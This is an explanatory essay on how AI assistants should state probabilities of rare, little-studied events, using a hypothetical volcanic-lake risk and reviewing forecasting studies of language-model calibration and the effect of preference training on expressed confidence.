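# How an AI Assistant Should Express Deep Ignorance About Very Unlikely Events

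## What it means to know little about a rare event

People sometimes ask AI assistants (chatbots built on large language models) how likely a rare, little-studied event is. An honest answer has to convey both how likely the event seems and how little evidence supports that estimate. Weather forecasters, doctors and intelligence analysts have worked on this problem for decades. Language models add a complication because developers usually finish them with preference training, which moves a model toward answers that people, or a model of their judgments, rate higher. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An answer that sounds humble may earn a good rating even if its number is wrong, and the models researchers have tested tend to overstate the probability of rare events.

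Suppose a user asks how likely a particular volcanic lake is to release a deadly cloud of gas in the next ten years. Scientists have hardly studied the lake, and the assistant knows little more than its name and location. It might reply "perhaps 5%" or "about 1 in 1,000, though I know little about this lake". Both replies sound modest, but the first probability is fifty times the second, and people living below the lake could reasonably leave after hearing the first reply and stay after hearing the second.

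Each reply contains a point estimate, which is a single probability for an event. Researchers call this figure verbalized confidence because the model writes it in its answer, which distinguishes it from the probabilities the model computes for its next words. The assistant here is in deep ignorance, meaning it has so little evidence that probabilities as far apart as 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 seem defensible.

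### Doubt about the event and doubt about the number

A speaker can be unsure whether something will happen and also unsure how probable it is. In *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019) illustrate the difference with a coin that someone has flipped and covered. Doubt about whether it shows heads can be expressed as a probability of ½, but there can also be doubt about whether ½ is the right probability. The coin may not balance perfectly, and a US penny spun on its edge reportedly lands heads only around 20% of the time. A trickster might even have supplied a two-headed coin, and van der Bles and colleagues note that this sort of suspicion is not easily expressed as a number.

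A probability of ½ for the coin is based on a good deal of knowledge about coins. Someone who says of the lake "fifty-fifty, either it happens or it doesn't" uses the same number to mean that they have no idea. Here, a middling probability is a number from roughly 5% to 50% that someone gives because they lack knowledge, not because they have evidence that the event is that likely. "Perhaps 5%" is at the low end of that range, which is partly why people mistake it for caution.

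Being unsure of a probability is not by itself a reason to move it toward 50%. Suppose, with invented figures, that one unstudied lake in a hundred holds enough gas to have a 4% chance of a release each decade, and that the other ninety-nine hold none. Nobody has sampled the lake the user is asking about, so its own chance could be 4% or zero. The figure to give is one hundredth of 4%, or 0.04%. (Doubt about the one-in-a-hundred share can raise that figure, but that takes a separate calculation.) The estimate is small even though a single day of measurements could multiply it by a hundred or cut it to zero.

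In March 2016, researchers lowered probes into Barombi Mbo, a 110-metre-deep crater lake in Cameroon near a city of more than 125,000 people. The 2021 review *Volcanic Lakes in Africa* reports that the gas pressure in the lake's deep water was far below the level needed for a burst.

Hedging is any softening of a claim, and people use the one word for three quite different acts:

- adding a qualifier, such as "though I know little about this lake";
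- widening a range, for instance from "1 in 2,000 to 1 in 500" to "1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100";
- moving the point estimate toward the middle, for instance from 0.1% to 5%.

An assistant can use a qualifier or a wider range to describe the state of the evidence, and can do so without changing its point estimate. If it raises the point estimate instead, the user will conclude that the lake is more dangerous, which may be false, and can't see that the change came from ignorance. In "perhaps 5%", the qualifier is harmless, but the number may mislead the user if the assistant raised it because it knew little.

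### The lake in figures

In a limnic eruption, a deep lake releases a cloud of carbon dioxide. The gas seeps into the lake from below, and the pressure at the bottom keeps it dissolved. In most lakes the layers mix periodically and the gas escapes gradually, but in a permanently stratified lake it can build up for decades or centuries. Once bubbles form and rise, they carry deep water up to lower pressure, where more gas comes out of solution and lifts more water. The cloud is heavier than air, so it flows down valleys. *An overview of the structure, hazards, and methods of investigation* (Tassi and Rouwet, 2014) reviews possible triggers, including landslides, cold rain, wind and spontaneous bubbling, and concludes that historical data will never show which of them caused the known disasters.

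*Evidence of “Lake Nyos-type” behavior in the geological record* (Mouhamed, Rouwet and colleagues, 2023) identifies only two lakes that have exploded in recent history, both in Cameroon. Lake Monoun killed 37 people on 15 August 1984. Lake Nyos killed 1,746 on 21 August 1986, according to RFI's *An Invisible Avalanche* (2026).

It is harder to say how many lakes could have done the same but did not. *Past, present and future of volcanic lake monitoring* introduced the first world database of volcanic lakes, which listed 474. Scientists had studied only about a fifth of them. *Volcanic Lakes in Africa* has since raised the African count from 97 to 220. Many of the listed lakes are poor comparisons because they mix too often to store gas. The count of eruptions is also uncertain. Written history for most of Africa starts only in the late 19th century, and many of the lakes are far from any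 town, so earlier eruptions may have left no record. Mouhamed and colleagues also review sediment evidence, much of it disputed, for older eruptions at Lake Pavin in France, Albano and Monticchio in Italy, and Lake Kivu on the border of Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

The real record therefore yields no clean rate, and the example needs one. So let the following be stipulated, as assumptions of about the right size and not as findings: there are 500 comparable lakes, people watched all of them for 100 years, and they saw exactly two deadly releases. The user's lake is one of the 500, and nothing known about it sets it apart. The base rate, meaning how often events of the same kind have happened among comparable cases, then follows by arithmetic:

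- 500 lakes × 100 years = 50,000 lake-years
- 2 releases ÷ 50,000 lake-years = 0.004% per lake per year
- 0.004% × 10 years = 0.04% per lake per decade, or 1 in 2,500

Against that base rate, "5%" overstates the risk 125-fold. The conclusion does not hang on the exact stipulations. Some researchers read a deposit at Lake Pavin as the trace of a limnic eruption in 1929; a third event of that kind would lift the rate to 0.06%, and 5% would still be more than eighty times too high. If only 100 of the 500 lakes were truly comparable, the rate would be 0.2% and the overstatement 25-fold. (Choosing the comparison group is a real difficulty, and the stipulation simply sets it aside.)

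The assistant gave the 5% for this lake alone, but it has no particular reason to worry about this lake, so it would have to give the same figure to anyone asking about any of the other 499. Five hundred lakes over ten decades make 5,000 lake-decades, and 5% of those is 250 deadly releases in a century, or about one every five months, whereas people saw two in total. The reply "about 1 in 1,000" implies five releases in a century. If releases strike independently and average five per century, about one century in eight will have two or fewer, so the stipulated record does not rule that reply out.

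This is a test of calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 2% of the events they give a 2% chance should happen. One lake is not enough for this test because, as *Communicating Uncertainty* in Issues in Science and Technology points out, a single event can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Over many forecasts, researchers found US rain forecasts well calibrated, while the foreign policy experts whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock followed for years were generally overconfident.

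An assistant that gave each of the 500 lakes a probability of 0.04% could be perfectly calibrated but no help to anyone who wanted to know which lake to worry about. Telling the lakes apart requires discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that are more likely. Proper scoring rules, under which forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true probability, reward both calibration and discrimination. The Brier score, for example, penalises the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For ranges, the corresponding measure is coverage, the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the stated range. If the true value falls outside a forecaster's 90% ranges much more than 10% of the time, the ranges are too narrow.

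### Odds and log odds

Odds and log odds show the differences between small probabilities more clearly than percentages do. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 5% gives odds of 0.05/0.95, or 1 to 19. Log odds are the logarithm of the odds. With base-10 logarithms, lowering the log odds by 1 divides the odds by ten.

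| Probability | Odds | Log odds (base 10) | Releases expected among 10,000 such lakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 5,000 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −0.95 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | −1.28 | 500 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −2.00 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −3.00 | 10 |
| 0.04% | 1 to 2,499 | −3.40 | 4 |
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | −4.00 | 1 |

The gap between 0.01% and 1% is less than one percentage point, but in base-10 log odds it is about 2, which is about the same as the gap between 1% and 50%. Similarly, going from 50% to 55% and going from 0.04% to 5% are both shifts of about five percentage points, but the first changes the log odds by 0.09 and the second by 2.12, more than twenty times as much.

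The log-odds scale is also the natural one for evidence. By Bayes' rule, a new observation multiplies the odds of an event by a ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the event is coming divided by its probability if it is not. A ratio of 1.2 is enough to move a probability from 50% to 55%. Justifying a move from 0.04% to 5% takes a ratio of about 130, which would require a striking discovery about the lake, and knowing nothing about the lake doesn't provide one.

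### What a wrong number costs

Suppose 1,000 people live below the lake and a release would kill them all. Raising the probability from 50% to 55% raises the expected deaths from 500 to 550. Raising it from 0.04% to 5% raises them from 0.4 to 50. Both changes add about 50 expected deaths, so on this measure the ratio between the old and new probabilities seems not to matter.

A difference in probability changes a decision only if it crosses the point at which someone would act differently. The villagers would leave at either 50% or 55%. But if the authorities would move the village once the ten-year risk passed 1%, they would move it at 5% and not at 0.04%. The same is true for any threshold between those two figures, which differ by a factor of 125. The assistant's choice of number could therefore decide whether 1,000 people lose their homes and fields, a large harm even if no gas is released.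 *The ramification of Cameroon’s Anglophone crisis* reports that the Nyos disaster displaced 4,500 people in addition to those it killed.

Human experts overstate rare dangers too, sometimes knowingly. *Volcanic Lakes in Africa* describes a "Nyos bias" among researchers, who have often treated other lakes that give off carbon dioxide as another Nyos. According to the review, this may be the most prudent view when in doubt, but it is unrealistic for some of the lakes.

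People can also overestimate the probability of an event because its consequences would be severe. In October 2005, public health experts answered a survey about the H5N1 bird flu virus, and most put the chance that it would begin to spread efficiently between people within three years at around 10%. Technology experts invited to the same meeting gave higher figures. Issues in Science and Technology suggests that they had most likely seen how worried the health experts were and inferred a high probability. But a 10% chance was reason enough to worry, because the experts expected the disease to kill 15% of those who caught it. Officials who seemed to imply a 70% chance would have looked alarmist afterwards, since no such pandemic came.

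The lowest estimate is still not necessarily the best one. The Cameroonian geologist Isaac Konfor Njilah recalls in allAfrica's *Il y a 40 ans, la catastrophe du lac Nyos au Cameroun* (2026) that the Nyos disaster took everyone by surprise, with no warning signal. Before the Monoun disaster, no such gas release from a lake had been recorded, so an assistant that relied only on the recorded frequency would have answered 0%. That answer is worse than a low estimate because no evidence can correct it. Multiplying odds of zero by any likelihood ratio still gives zero.

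Small probabilities can also justify cheap precautions. A risk of 0.04% would not justify evacuating the village, but 0.4 expected deaths may well be worth a few days of sampling the deep water, which is the only way to recognise a gas-charged lake of the Nyos type. If the samples showed a dangerous amount of gas, engineers could install pipes to release it. They put the first degassing pipe into Nyos in 2001, and RFI reports that experts now agree the lake no longer poses the danger it did in 1986, though it still needs monitoring. If the assistant had said "one in a million", the expected deaths would have been 0.001 and the survey would have looked like a waste of money.

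## Do language models overstate rare events?

To tell whether a forecaster overstates rare events, researchers need to know how likely the events were, but in the real world they can observe only what happened. A lake with a 0.04% chance of a release this decade and a lake with a 1% chance will both almost certainly go without one. In a simulated world, researchers can estimate the chance by running the same decade many times.

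In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) tested 24 language models on forecasts about simulated worlds. They paused each world at a chosen moment, gave the models a written report on its state and asked what would happen next. Then they replayed the world 1,000 times from that moment, changing only the random numbers. If an event happened in 12 of the 1,000 replays, they took its true probability to be 1.2%.

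### Rare events in a simulated city

The main test of rare events used Micropolis, the open-source release of the city-building game SimCity. Lee and colleagues let 15 of its ready-made cities run without a player and paused them after 20 and 30 game years. At each pause, the models answered 25 yes-or-no questions about each of four periods, from three to ten years ahead, for a total of 3,000 questions per model. Many concerned disasters, such as a nuclear meltdown, a train crash or a pair of earthquakes. Of the 3,000 questions, 940 counted as rare, meaning that the event happened in at least one replay but in no more than 5% of them.

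Every model overstated the probability of the rare events. The events happened in 1.5% of replays on average, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%, roughly three to twenty times too high. More capable models tended to overshoot less, with a rank correlation of −0.68 between average forecast and score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many public benchmarks into one scale.

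Squared error barely registers differences between small probabilities, so the researchers scored the rare questions with a logarithmic penalty. For a true probability *q* and a forecast *f*, the penalty in bits is

*q* log₂(*q*/*f*) + (1 − *q*) log₂((1 − *q*)/(1 − *f*))

The error, measured in bits, is zero when the forecast equals the true probability. If the true probability is 1.5%, a forecast of 5% has an error of 0.025 bits and a forecast of 30% has an error of 0.42. Someone who answered 5% to every rare question would have averaged 0.035 bits. Every model did worse than that. The best, GPT-5.5, averaged 0.048, and the worst, Qwen3.5-Flash, averaged 0.599.

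That comparison is harsh on the models, because only someone who already knew that all 940 events were at or below 5% would have picked 5% for all of them. A fairer baseline is the average frequency of the same event in the other cities over the same length of time. Sixteen of the 24 models did better than this baseline, even though it uses replays that the models never saw.

The lake's release is far rarer than these events. An event with a probability of 0.04% has about a two-in-three chance of never occurring in 1,000 replays, and the rare set leaves out the 826 questions about events that never occurred. So the result concerns events with a chance of about 1 in 70, and the largest average overstatement was about twentyfold. A hundredfold overstatement, like "5%" for the lake, is an extrapolation. If models seldom went below a few percent however rare the event, the overstatement would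 grow as the true probability shrank and would reach that size, but we can't tell from these questions whether they do.

### Too low on likely events

The second test used Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which five computer-run civilisations compete. Lee and colleagues paused eight games at turn 60 and replayed each to turn 210. On 300 rare questions, such as whether a civilisation would be wiped out, the models' average forecasts ranged from 13% to 34%, against a true average of 2%. Again, no model did better than forecasting 5% for every question, and only nine did better than using the frequencies from the other games as forecasts.

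The same models underestimated the probability of more likely events. On 750 questions with true probabilities spread evenly between 5% and 95%, the average forecast was 31%, while the true average was 50%. On 50 questions about near-certain events, with a true average of 98%, every model did worse than answering 50% every time would have.

The forecasts hardly followed the true probabilities, with a correlation of 0.19 between the two. In the set of 750, events with a true probability of about 9% received an average forecast of 26%, and events with a true probability of about 91% received an average forecast of 38%. Softening good estimates would also pull high and low forecasts together, but it would keep the events in roughly the right order, which these models mostly failed to do.

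Doing well on the rare questions in this game was therefore no sign of skill. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5 Nano ranked first and second of the 24 models on rare events, but 22nd and 23rd on the mid-range questions. Both gave low estimates for nearly everything, which scores well when all the events are unlikely. An assistant with that habit would give a reassuringly small figure for the lake whether or not the lake was dangerous.

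The models also gave ranges for 300 numerical questions, such as how many cities a civilisation would capture. Their ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile should have contained 90% of outcomes, but contained between 22% and 77%. Coverage alone can't show whether the ranges were too narrow or centred in the wrong place. The upper limits in particular were too low. Outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded the models' 75th percentile 56% of the time, when they should have done so at most a quarter of the time.

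The same error appeared outside the games. Lee and colleagues gave 28 models historical records of measles in US states, covering 1,339 seasons between 1928 and 1962. In forecasts made twenty weeks ahead, the real counts exceeded the models' 75th percentile 82% of the time. So a model can overestimate the chance of a rare disaster and underestimate the possible size of an outbreak.

The models overreacted to new evidence, whereas a generally timid forecaster would have adjusted too little. In another part of the Freeciv test, they answered a question, received one new fact about the game and answered again. Their forecasts moved by 17 percentage points on average, although the facts shifted the true probabilities by only about 7. With no new fact, the forecasts moved by less than 3 points.

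### Ignorance can look like hedging

The 940 questions in the city results were in the rare set because their true probabilities were low, and any forecaster who lacks information will give estimates that look too high on questions chosen that way. The results therefore don't establish that models hedge by moving their point estimates toward the middle.

Suppose 80 events each have a 1% chance of happening and 20 others each have a 60% chance, but the forecaster can't tell which are which. On average, 80 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.60 = 12.8 of the 100 will happen, so the best forecast for each event is 12.8%, and that forecast is perfectly calibrated. But if a researcher who knows the true probabilities looks only at the 80 rare events, the forecaster will appear to have overstated their chances almost thirteenfold, even though the same forecast is far too low for the other 20.

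Lowering the number would repair the score on the rare events and spoil the score on the whole set, as these figures for squared error show:

| Forecast given to all 100 events | Events it implies | Events expected | Average squared distance from the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 12.8 | 0.070 |
| 12.8% | 12.8 | 12.8 | 0.056 |
| 25% | 25 | 12.8 | 0.071 |

Only the forecaster who answers 25% is hedging in the harmful sense. To detect this, a researcher has to count how many of the events that received a given forecast happened.

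The same arithmetic applies to the simulated city. The true probabilities average about 18% across all 3,000 questions, including those about events that never happened and events that almost always did. Someone who knew that average but couldn't tell the questions apart should have answered 18% every time, which is twelve times the true average for the rare events. On the rare questions, 20 of the 24 models were more accurate than a constant answer of 18%, so most could tell rare events from common ones to some extent.

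Freeciv provides even clearer evidence that much of the overshoot comes from how the questions were chosen. On the 300 rare questions, the frequencies taken from the other games averaged 17%, not far below the models' average of 21%, and hedging cannot have raised those frequencies because they are simple counts. The choice of questions can also make forecasts look too low. Among the 750 mid-range questions, the forecasts below 10% averaged 4.9%, while the true probabilities of those events averaged 44%. Part of that gap was unavoidable because the set contained no event with a true probability below 5%.

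Some of the models' ignorance was unavoidable too. The replays started from the complete state of the simulated world, whereas the models had only a written report, so even a perfect reasoner might not have been able to work out the true probabilities. But in a third simulation, of an epidemic, the report contained enough information for a much better forecast. Lee and colleagues put the report's figures into textbook equations for the spread of an infection, and only seven of the 24 models forecast better than the equations did.

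### Asking one question at a time

The overshoot depended on how many questions a prompt contained, which ignorance does not explain. The main city test put 50 questions in each prompt. Lee and colleagues repeated part of it with eight models and five cities, using between one and 100 questions per prompt. Forecasts for rare events were on average 7 percentage points too high with 50 questions per prompt, nearly 10 points too high with four, and 15 points too high with one.

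The models received the same reports in every version and were about equally good at telling likely events from unlikely ones, since the correlation between their forecasts and the true probabilities stayed between 0.60 and 0.65. Yet the overshoot doubled, when it should have stayed about the same if the models overshot only because they could not distinguish the events. This matters for the lake because someone who consults an assistant about it will probably ask one question rather than fifty.

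Another possible explanation, besides hedging, is that GPT-5 Mini copied an example from the prompt. The prompt illustrated the answer format with two made-up probabilities, 0.65 and 0.03, and the model answered exactly 0.65 to 24.5% of the questions it received singly but only 1.9% of those it received in pairs. Leaving out every answer of 0.65 lowered the average penalty for single questions from 0.241 to 0.208 bits, compared with 0.139 for pairs, so copying may explain part of the difference but apparently not most of it.

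In Freeciv, putting many questions in one prompt also improved the scores on rare events, and there it looks like a general lowering of the numbers. On 231 mid-range questions that appeared in both versions, the average forecast fell from 42% to 33%, further below the true average of 49%. (The two runs took place on different dates and partly on different servers, so the number of questions may not be the only cause.)

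A separate test offers a weaker hint that missing knowledge does not fully explain the errors on rare events. Lee and colleagues asked the models to mark 206 statements about the workings of Micropolis as true, false or unknown. After adjustment for general capability, models that knew more did better on the mid-range questions, with a partial correlation of 0.59, but the correlation was only 0.12 on the rare questions. With 24 models, this is far from proof that the errors on rare events come from poor calibration, and the researchers do not treat it as proof.

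Other features of the set-up may have raised the models' estimates. In the city prompt, the researchers warned against overconfidence and told the models that the Brier score would decide the results. Under that score, answering 5% when the truth is 0.04% adds only 0.0025 to the penalty, so there is little incentive to work out a small probability carefully. The researchers did not test whether naming the logarithmic score would have changed the answers. They also requested the lowest level of reasoning each model offered. In a small check, seven models answered 200 Freeciv questions with more reasoning, and five of the models improved slightly, but none of the questions was about a rare event.

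### Hedging in the models' own words

More direct evidence comes from what models write before they give a probability. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system that the investment firm Bridgewater built on language models. It reports that the models hedge toward 50%, turning a justified 85% into something like 60%. Even when an outcome was certain, the models often gave 95% and explained that "unexpected things might happen, and we need to be safe". Alur and colleagues suspect that preference training causes this hedging, a possibility the next section examines, and they correct the final probabilities statistically.

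The paper gives two examples from OpenAI's o3 model. In one, the model had to forecast whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later, on 20 August 2024. The record had stood for 14 years, and the model used this to estimate a chance of about 0.13% per week that someone would break it, which comes to a little more than 0.5% over a month. Its final answer was a 97% chance that Cielo would keep the record. That leaves a 3% chance of losing it, more than five times what its starting estimate implied.

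Most of that increase reflected evidence rather than hedging. The model factored in that swimmers break records disproportionately at major meets and that the Paris Olympics fell within the month, which would lead a reasonable forecaster to raise the estimate for that month. It also allowed for a faulty update to the Wikipedia page used to settle the question. But after reaching 98%, it subtracted one more point "to hedge these low-but-non-zero unknowns", although it had already counted them.

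The last step raised the chance of a broken record from 2% to 3%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.5. Adding the same percentage point to a smaller estimate would distort it far more. If an assistant worked out 0.04% for the lake and added one percentage point to be safe, it would answer 1.04%, twenty-six times its own estimate. So a habit that does almost no harm on ordinary questions could produce a large error on the lake.

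The other example is weaker. The model lowered its estimate that an index of US corporate bonds would rise over a month from 62% to 60%. It gave reasons for the change, including possible news from the US Federal Reserve, and 60% is only one point below the historical frequency it had found. Alur and colleagues chose both traces as illustrations, so the traces show that the habit exists but not how common it is.

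### Judging forecasters by their surprises

FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (2026) gives evidence that language models can understate the chance of unlikely events. FutureSearch, which runs a forecasting benchmark, had human experts review 130 of the worst forecasts made by an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6. The agent gave an 8% chance that the UN Security Council would adopt a ceasefire resolution without a US veto by the end of the year, although it described how this could happen and named a precedent. The Council adopted such a resolution on 17 November 2025, by the route the agent had described. The agent also gave a 10% chance to confirmed direct contact between the US and Venezuelan governments, and President Trump telephoned Nicolás Maduro that November.

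These two cases alone do not show that 8% and 10% were too low. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives an 8% chance to each of a hundred events, about eight of them will happen, and those eight will be among the forecaster's worst forecasts. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues analysed this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2017). According to Lee and colleagues' summary of the result, forecasters who exaggerate the chance of extreme events score better if they are scored only on the occasions when such an event happened.

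The stipulated record for the volcanic lakes, two releases in 5,000 lake-decades, shows how strong the effect is. If a judge looks only at the two lake-decades with releases, a forecaster who always answers 90% has a Brier score of 0.01, while one who always answers 0.04% scores 0.999, almost the worst possible. Over all 5,000 lake-decades, the first forecaster scores 0.81 and the second 0.0004. Newspapers and inquiries tend to judge forecasts only on the cases where a disaster happened, because they start from the disaster.

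Choosing questions by their true probability is different from choosing them by outcome. Lee and colleagues compared forecasts on the 940 rare questions in the simulated city with the true probabilities, not with single outcomes, so a forecaster who knew those probabilities would get a perfect result. The same forecaster would look terrible if judged only on disasters that occurred.

The audit can show a gap between an agent's analysis and the probability it gives. In the clearest case, the agent had to estimate how likely it was that voters would cast more than 1.3 million ballots in New York's 2025 mayoral election. It multiplied the 1.1 million primary votes by 1.22, the usual ratio of general-election votes to primary votes, and got 1.34 million. Then it called the ratio unstable and gave a 25% chance of passing the threshold. More than 2 million people voted.

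Moving toward 50% cannot explain that answer. A forecaster who partly believed the calculation might have said 60%, and one who gave it no weight might have said 50%, but the agent went below 50%. FutureSearch compares this to an old forecasters' adage that things don't happen. An agent with that leaning would err, if at all, by giving the lake too low a probability. The audit also found the opposite mistake when the agent gave an 85% chance to a steep fall in the Argentine peso that did not occur.

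### Forecasts on real questions

The natural way to settle whether language models overstate rare events would be to collect many real events to which models gave, say, less than a 1% chance, and count how many happened. The large studies of real questions help less with this than their size suggests.

In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) tested models on 1,367 real events from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if something happens. They report small calibration errors for many models. But their prompts included the latest market prices, which are themselves probability estimates backed by many people's money. A model that stays near the price will be about as well calibrated as the market, but it has no market price to follow when the question is about an unstudied lake.

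An overall calibration error is also a poor measure of accuracy for small probabilities. A model that gave 5% to many events as improbable as the lake's release would show a gap of only five percentage points, in a single band of the scale. Lee and colleagues cite earlier statistical work showing that good calibration over all questions does not carry over well to rare events.

Testing forecasts in the lowest probability band also takes a great many questions. Among 1,000 independent events with a 0.04% chance each, most likely none will happen. Yang and colleagues used 1,367 events containing 72,136 yes-or-no propositions. Many of these propositions belong to the same event, such as one for each team that might win a championship, so their outcomes are not independent and they provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions would.

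In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models the text of 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without news or market prices. On questions resolved after mid-2025, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Always stating the overall frequency of "yes" would have scored about 0.216, so reading the questions helped the models only a little. A constant forecast scores 0.216 only if roughly a third of the questions resolved one way and two thirds the other, so these averages are weak evidence about events with a chance of 1 in 1,000.

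Li and colleagues remark that the leading models converge on the same hedged predictions. As evidence, they report that the average correlation between the models' errors rose from 0.42 to 0.62 on recent questions. A shared bias toward middling probabilities would produce that pattern, but so would shared gaps in knowledge or shared overconfidence. They also cite a 2025 study by Nel, which found leading models systematically overconfident on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi.

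### Comparison with the best human forecasters

Language models with good tools now do about as well on the usual forecasting tests as superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Their trouble with rare events therefore needs an explanation other than poor forecasting in general. On 498 real questions from a benchmark called ForecastBench, the system that Alur and colleagues built had a Brier score of 0.1076 (lower is better), against 0.1110 for the median superforecaster answer and 0.1451 for the general public. The difference between the system and the superforecasters was small enough to be due to chance. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, where most of the ForecastBench-Sim team work, reported that AI models had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench.

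Market prices were harder for the Bridgewater system to match. On 1,610 questions from heavily traded prediction markets, the system scored 0.1258 and the market price scored 0.1106, where lower is better. The system's results also depended on several agents searching the news separately and a supervising agent resolving their disagreements. A person who asks a chatbot about a lake may get something closer to the single unaided answers that Li and colleagues tested.

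A model can match human forecasters on these benchmarks and still make large errors on rare events. Suppose one question in five concerned an event as improbable as a release from the lake, and a model answered 5% to each. Its average Brier score would worsen by about 0.0005. The gap between the Bridgewater system and the superforecasters was seven times as large, and still too small to distinguish from chance.

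Superforecasters might not do better on the lake, either. According to Lee and colleagues, forecasting tournaments have not yet been able to assess people's accuracy on low-probability questions about long-run risks, because those questions take too long to resolve and the events almost never happen.

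## Why a stated number drifts toward the middle

Most of what researchers have measured since 2024 suggests that preference training rewards confidence. The idea that it makes models hedge their forecasts is plausible, and people have suspected it since at least that year.

### How preference training works

Developers begin with a base model, which has learned only to predict the next word in a huge body of text. They fine-tune it on examples of good answers so that it responds to requests. Preference training follows, and in RLHF it has three steps:

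1. Raters compare two replies to the same request and choose the better one.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on those choices. It reads a request and a reply and outputs a single number, the reward.
3. Developers adjust the language model, a little at a time, so that its replies earn higher rewards.

The rewards have to predict the raters' choices. If replies A and B get the rewards *R*_A and *R*_B, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(*R*_A − *R*_B)). That chance is 50% if the rewards are equal, 73% if A's reward is one point higher and 95% if it is three points higher. A common variant, direct preference optimization, trains the language model on the choices without a separate reward model.

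None of these steps checks a forecast against what happened. Suppose a rater compares two replies about the volcanic lake, one giving "about 0.04%" and the other "perhaps 5%, though it is hard to be sure". The rater has to choose within minutes, long before the ten-year forecast period ends. The second reply sounds more modest, and if the rater remembers the 1986 disaster at Lake Nyos, 0.04% may look like a figure that would have embarrassed a forecaster then, whereas nobody could call 5% a blunder.

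Experience won't correct the rater either. A person would have to follow about 150 forecasts of 2% to have a 95% chance of seeing even one of the events happen, and until then 2% and 0.1% look the same. The hypothesis is that if raters choose the modest reply slightly more often for these reasons, the reward model will pick up the pattern and the language model will learn to give larger numbers.

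### Where the claim came from

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, built a forecasting system from GPT-4 and a news search. On 914 questions from forecasting platforms, it had a Brier score of 0.179, against 0.149 for the combined forecasts of the platforms' users. In a separate set of questions, the system beat this crowd when the crowd was unsure, with forecasts between 30% and 70%, but did worse when the crowd was nearly certain. Halawi and colleagues thought this was because the system rarely gave low probabilities, and they suggested that the underlying cause was the model's "tendency to hedge predictions due to its safety training". (Safety training is a looser term for training meant to make a model cautious and harmless, and much of it is preference training.)

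They support this with the questions on which the crowd's forecast was within five points of 0% or 100%. On those questions, the system's accuracy was 7% higher (apparently compared with the crowd's), but its Brier score was 0.04 worse. Accuracy depends only on whether a forecast is on the right side of 50%, so mild hedging does not affect it. A forecaster who answered 20% instead of 0% for events that never happened would worsen their Brier score by the same 0.04.

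The forecasts were probably too far from 0% and 100%, but the study does not show why. All 14 language models that Halawi and colleagues tested were instruction-tuned, so there was no base model for comparison. The system's design could also have contributed. Its main prompt included an instruction to check for over- or underconfidence, and its final forecast was a trimmed mean of six forecasts. If four of them were 0.04% and two were 5%, dropping the highest and the lowest and averaging the rest would give about 1.3%.

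Halawi and colleagues also posted a summary on the forum LessWrong, *Approaching human level forecasting with language models*, where a commenter raised a more basic objection. The commenter argued that since the system was well calibrated, its middling numbers were its best estimates, given that it had less information than the crowd. The researchers replied that the models rarely give values below about 5% even when the evidence supports them, and that this need not hurt calibration.

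That reply works only if very unlikely events get the same forecast as likelier ones, as in the earlier mixture of 1% and 60% events that all got 12.8%. This is the commenter's explanation. If the model gave 5% only to events it could tell were rarer than that, a calibration plot would show it.

The plots show some hedging. Events with forecasts near 0% happened less often than the system predicted, and events with forecasts near 100% happened more often. But the gap was small enough that Halawi and colleagues could not improve the forecasts with standard statistical corrections. Most of the drift toward the middle therefore probably came from ignorance, and a little from underconfidence. The researchers hypothesized that safety training caused the underconfidence, but the study provides no evidence for that link. *Forecasting with LLMs*, a later forum essay, also presents it as a hypothesis.

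### Raters and reward models penalise doubt

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that raters preferred plain statements to expressions of either uncertainty or emphatic certainty. If preference training taught models to be modest, one would expect raters to prefer modest replies. The study used four data sets of paired texts that developers had used to train an open reward model. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones, a small but statistically significant difference. Emphatic phrases like "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%).

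The reward model trained on these data had a much stronger bias. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, with different opening phrases as the replies. Plain openings earned 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and uncertain ones −1.86. By the formula above, a lead of 5.89 points predicts that a rater would choose the plain reply 99.7% of the time, although the raters' real leaning was slight. (The replies were only openings such as "I think it's", with no city named, so the scores may not carry over to complete answers.)

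The language models changed in the same direction. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the base version and the version with only supervised fine-tuning used more expressions of doubt than of certainty, while the version with RLHF used more expressions of certainty. Meta's Llama 2 models showed the same shift from the base to the chat versions.

Reward models treat confidence scores much as they treat phrases. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) paired identical answers, adding a high confidence score (7 to 10 out of 10) to one copy and a low score (0 to 3) to the other. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even when raters had rejected the answer. On a set of common-sense questions, language models without preference training gave confidence scores across the scale, while those with it mostly gave scores near the top.

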